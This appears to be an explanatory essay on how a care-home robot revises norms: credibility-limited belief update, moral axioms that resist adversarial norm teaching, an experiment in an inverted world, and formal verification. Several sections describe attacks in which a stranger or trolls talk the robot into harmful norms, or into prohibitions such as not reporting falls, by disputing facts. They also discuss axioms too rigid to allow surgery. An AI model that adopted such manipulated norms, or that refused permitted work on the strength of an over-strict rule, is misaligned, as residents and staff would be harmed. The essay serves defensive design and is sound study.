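Nicolas Schwind had already dropped single-sentence closure in 2025. According to Booth and Varzinczak, his theory has the opposite fault of being too rigid, because once an added detail makes a credible sentence incredible, no further detail can make it credible again. Suppose the message about the article adds that the robot may disclose Anna's psychiatric history, and the robot finds this incredible. Under Schwind's condition, the robot must still refuse the message after learning that Anna gave the journalist those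 records herself, whereas Booth and Varzinczak's theory lets it accept.

A similar choice arises when someone reports that the world has changed. Suppose the robot does not know whether Anna is awake or unconscious, and her stepson reports that she has just signed a release form, which she could have done only if she was awake. Research on credibility-limited update offers several ways to handle this. One drops any possible world in which the reported change could not credibly have happened, so the robot would conclude from the stepson's word that Anna is awake. Another leaves such worlds as they were, so the robot still considers it possible that she is unconscious and has signed nothing. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) extends this research by adding partial acceptance, so the robot might believe that somebody has signed the form without believing that it was Anna.

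These theories describe how an agent behaves once it has a core, a weakening function or a credible set, but someone else has to supply it. Booth and Varzinczak's credible set also depends only on the sentence and the agent's beliefs, not on the speaker, so a stranger who invents the newspaper article gets the same result as a nurse who has seen the contract. The home could avoid this by giving the robot "the stranger says that Anna has agreed" as the input and letting it decide what follows from that.

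### Right by luck

Olson proposes a standard for norms, starting from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's account of luck in knowledge. Gullible Joe believes whatever his friends tell him. As a joke, they tell him that the moon is made of cheese, and by coincidence it is. Joe's belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because he would have believed his friends even if they were wrong. A scientist who tested the moon with instruments would know, because they would have given a different reading if it were made of rock.

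Olson applies this to an agent that learns norms only from other people:

1. Some moral norms are objectively true, whatever anyone believes. "Do not harm" is his example.
2. The agent's norms depend entirely on the verdicts its teachers give.
3. The teachers could easily have given the opposite verdicts. They might have been internet trolls, or tired, or joking, or a different random sample of people.
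4. In those situations harming would still be wrong, but the agent would believe that it was permissible.
5. A belief that is true here but would be false in many similar situations is true by luck, and so is not knowledge.

The same argument applies to factual beliefs learned from others, but Olson thinks agents can escape it by checking those beliefs against what they observe. They cannot, however, observe that something is wrong. In his view, an agent can justify a norm only by a more basic norm, and the chain of justification has to end in norms the agent takes as given.

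The first premise assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what people think. Olson does not argue for it, but says he is unsure what ethics has to offer without it. A care home that does not want its privacy policy to rest on that assumption can, for practical purposes, replace "true" with "what the home's management endorses after careful thought". By that standard, a robot whose norms change with whoever speaks to it will still be right only by luck.

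The third premise is more vulnerable. It is plausible for a chatbot that learns from anonymous users, but much less so for a robot that learns from trained nurses whose instructions a manager reviews. Those nurses could not easily teach it that harming residents is fine. The argument is therefore an objection to learning from just anyone, but not to all learning from other people.

### Norms that follow from axioms

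Olson's remedy gives the agent a few moral axioms, basic norms about very general kinds of action, and lets it derive more specific norms with the help of factual knowledge:

```
axiom:        harming is impermissible
fact:         driving drunk is a way of harming
conclusion:   driving drunk is impermissible
```

If people then tell the agent that drunk driving is fine, it records that they believe this but does not adopt the belief. When the axioms don't settle a question, as with table manners, the agent adopts the norms of the people around it, whoever they are.

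Olson's formal definition doesn't fully achieve this. It lets the agent adopt a norm from others whenever the axioms fail to prove that same norm, so an agent could derive that drunk driving is impermissible and also adopt the view that it is permissible. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) avoids this problem with a rule that counts others' beliefs only if the agent has derived no verdict of any kind on the action.

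Olson's ban on breaking agreements could be the axiom that applies to the stranger's instruction. If the store also records that the home has promised residents confidentiality, and that telling everyone would break this promise, the robot derives a ban and refuses. If either fact is missing, the axioms don't settle the matter, and the decision depends on how much the robot trusts the man. Under Olson's method for combining testimony, one statement with a reliability of 0.9 gives an average support of 0.95, above his threshold of 0.9, so the robot would obey. With a reliability of 0.3, the average is 0.65 and it would not.

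### The inverted world

Olson tested the remedy with a task from developmental psychology in which researchers ask people whether an action would be all right if someone in authority allowed it. People tend to say yes about conventions, such as which bathroom a boy may use, but no about moral matters, such as hitting one's brother.

He took 133 descriptions of wrongdoing from earlier studies, which yielded 109 distinct test questions, or probes, 34 of them moral and 75 conventional. The system learned the usual norms in the normal world and the opposite norms in the inverted world, for instance that people should hit each other and eat with their fingers. The right response in the inverted world is to reject the inverted moral norms and adopt the inverted conventions.

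The system ran on Companions, a general reasoning architecture from Northwestern University, with seven axioms. Six forbid harming, lying, acting unfairly, breaking agreements, restricting someone's freedom and cutting off access to necessary resources. The seventh requires helping. Olson compared this system with the same system without axioms:

| Probes answered correctly | With axioms | Without axioms |
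|---|---|---|
| Normal world, all probes | 109 of 109 | 109 of 109 |
| Inverted world, moral | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Inverted world, conventional | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The system also gave the expected axiom as its reason for 26 of the 28 correct moral answers. For the other two, it gave a different but understandable one. For example, it classed coercing someone with a gun as harm rather than as a restriction of freedom.

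The moral errors involved the duty to help. The system correctly answered only one of the seven probes that depended on this duty, but all 27 that depended on a prohibition. As in Olson's calculus for conflicting instructions, a prohibition extends to more specific actions but a duty does not, so the duty to help did not block the instruction not to help an injured person. This would be a serious gap in a care home. If the stranger told the robot not to call a nurse when Anna falls, the duty to help would not make it refuse. Olson suggests writing more specific duties, or having the system work out that failing to help would cause harm.

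The score of zero without axioms was inevitable, because that system adopts whatever it learns. The comparison shows that the axioms work, but not whether they work better than a simpler defence, such as ignoring unreliable speakers. Olson also added 120 facts and 20 rules to the system's background knowledge, including a rule that banishing someone for being disabled is discrimination. Where the earlier studies disagreed about whether an action was a moral matter, he chose the label that fitted the axioms. The score of 28 out of 34 therefore partly reflects how well he prepared the system for these questions, and an unprepared system might do worse.

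### Who chooses the axioms, and who corrects them?

The axioms also come from people, so an opponent can object that whether they are right is as much a matter of luck as it is for any other testimony. Olson replies that the axioms should be few and abstract, so that they depend less on one society's outlook. The people who write them should also imagine, as John Rawls proposed, that they don't know what place they will have in society. Olson argues that such people would be a reliable source, so their axioms would be right in most similar situations. In an earlier paper, Olson described the axioms as norms that humans collectively agree upon.

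This reply makes the difference between axioms and learned norms one of degree, because if testimony from careful authors can be right by more than luck, so can testimony from careful nurses. Olson himself doubts that he has fully answered the objection.

Applying an abstract axiom also depends more on the facts. The home's manager and Anna's stepson can both accept that one must not harm residents and still disagree about whether it harms Anna if her family hears about her illness without her agreement.

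A wrong axiom is hard to correct because the mechanism that blocks trolls also blocks honest critics. For example, an unqualified ban on harming forbids a surgeon to cut into a willing patient, and the agent would still derive this no matter how many doctors told it that surgery is permissible. Olson lists such overly strict judgments among the problems he has not solved, along with biased axioms and the system's inability to question its own axioms. He suggests that an axiom might instead supply a reason against an action, with a person making the final decision.

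A home could also use the testimony that the robot rejects. The robot already stores what other people believe, so it could report to the manager any norm that several trusted staff have stated but its axioms have blocked. If the nurses keep telling it that giving injections is permissible, the manager will see that the ban on harm needs an exception. The robot would still follow its axioms in the meantime. The manager needs a separate way to change them, which no one can use just by talking to the robot, and the home has to protect that access as carefully as the axioms themselves.

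### Attacking the facts instead

An attacker can get around the axiom against harming without disputing it. If he persuades the agent that drunk driving harms no one, the axiom no longer applies to it. The agent then relies on what people say, and may adopt the norm that drunk driving is fine.

The designer cannot make the factual link permanent, because it is sometimes false. As Olson points out, driving drunk in a video game hurts nobody, so the agent should reach a different verdict in that case. The designer can reply that facts, unlike norms, can be checked by observation. Checking works fairly well for drunk driving, since accident records are plentiful, but less well for the care robot. If the stranger says that nobody minds when others know about their health, the robot may never see the embarrassment or family quarrel that follows a disclosure.

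The home could also list the facts on which its prohibitions depend and require stronger evidence for changing them, for example by treating a denial as not credible unless a nurse confirms it. It could base important prohibitions on more than one axiom. If telling everyone both harms residents and breaks an agreement with them, the stranger has to undermine two facts. When a prohibition loses its factual support, the robot could keep following it and ask a person, instead of immediately adopting whatever others believe. A truth maintenance system, which records the justifications for each belief, could identify the affected prohibitions.

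The opposite attack may be worse. If the stranger convinces the robot that reporting a fall harms the resident because the fuss distresses her, the robot derives that it must not report falls, and this conclusion outranks anything the nurses tell it about what is permissible. Olson's experiment contains a harmless version of this error. In the inverted world, the system with axioms adopted every convention except the one about talking back to a teacher, because its background knowledge connected talking back with harm. A home should therefore screen facts that create prohibitions as strictly as facts that remove them, and the robot should tell the nurses which fact made it refuse.

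### Who may change which norms?

A robot can avoid many of these problems by checking whether a speaker has the authority to make a change. Kasenberg and colleagues, whose shopping robot accepts new norms in conversation, suggest that only trusted users should be able to remove norms, and that some moral norms should perhaps be permanent. But new norms take priority over old ones in their system, so a user who may only add norms could still defeat a ban by adding a duty to do what it forbids. A system that restricts removing norms must therefore also restrict adding them, or use fixed priorities that new norms cannot override.

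A care home might divide the authority like this:

| Person | What the person may change |
|---|---|
| Visitor | nothing directly, but may report facts for the staff to confirm |
| Resident | consent and objections concerning her own information |
| Nurse | instructions about the care of particular residents |
| Manager | general norms and priorities |
| Manager and an outside ethics adviser together | moral axioms and the rules about who may change what |

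Under these rules, the robot would refuse the stranger's instruction without assessing its content. It would also refuse a nurse's instruction to ignore all objections, because that instruction is a general norm. EVOLP's nested assertions could represent the last row, so that an axiom changes only after both approvals.

A manager with authority can still judge badly, so the home needs the axioms to catch mistakes. The robot also has to know who is speaking. A stranger can lie about being the manager, just as he can lie about other facts, so a login or a staff card is better evidence than his word.

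### Why a proof can lapse

Before a change takes effect, the home can check what the new rules would do. Testing covers selected cases, whereas formal verification tries to prove that a property holds in every case. A common method is model checking, in which a program examines every state that a system can reach. Dennis, Bentzen, Lindner and Fisher applied it to ethical reasoners in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021). They attach a guard, a formula that is true only where a rule should apply, to each part of the ethical rules that depends on context. A model checker can then establish that, in every context, the agent respects the key values of the people concerned.

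This works for contexts that the designer has described in advance, such as an ordinary visit and a medical emergency. A new norm raises a different problem. Suppose the care robot has one disclosure rule:

```
tell ← relative, not blocked.
```

The home wants a proof that the robot never tells when a resident has blocked disclosure. The visitor may or may not be a relative, and the resident may or may not have blocked disclosure, so there are four cases. `tell` and `blocked` are never true together, because the only rule for `tell` requires that `blocked` does not hold. A manager then adds a second rule:

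```
tell ← hospital, next_of_kin.
```

There are now 16 cases, and in two of them the robot tells even though the resident has blocked disclosure. The original proof was correct, but it assumed that `tell` had only one rule, and the new rule made that assumption false.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the proof after each change and use the new rule only if the proof succeeds. If the home knows all the possible rules beforehand, it could instead check every combination in advance, but 20 optional rules give more than a million combinations. The home also may not anticipate rules that the robot learns from cases or conversation.

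Another option is to add the integrity constraint `← tell, blocked`. As long as the constraint stays in an ordinary logic program, no added rule can produce a stable model in which the robot tells despite a block. But the two bad cases then have no stable model, so the robot can't draw any conclusions. The home can prove once that the robot will never derive a forbidden disclosure, but after every change it has to check that the robot can still reach a decision.

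Even this lasting proof covers only the word `blocked`. If someone deletes the rule that records `blocked` when a resident objects, the constraint still holds and the robot ignores her. The home should therefore state the property in terms of the resident's actions: the robot must not tell from the moment she objects until she withdraws her objection. The check then has to cover the rules that record objections as well as those that permit disclosure, so it would detect a missing rule.
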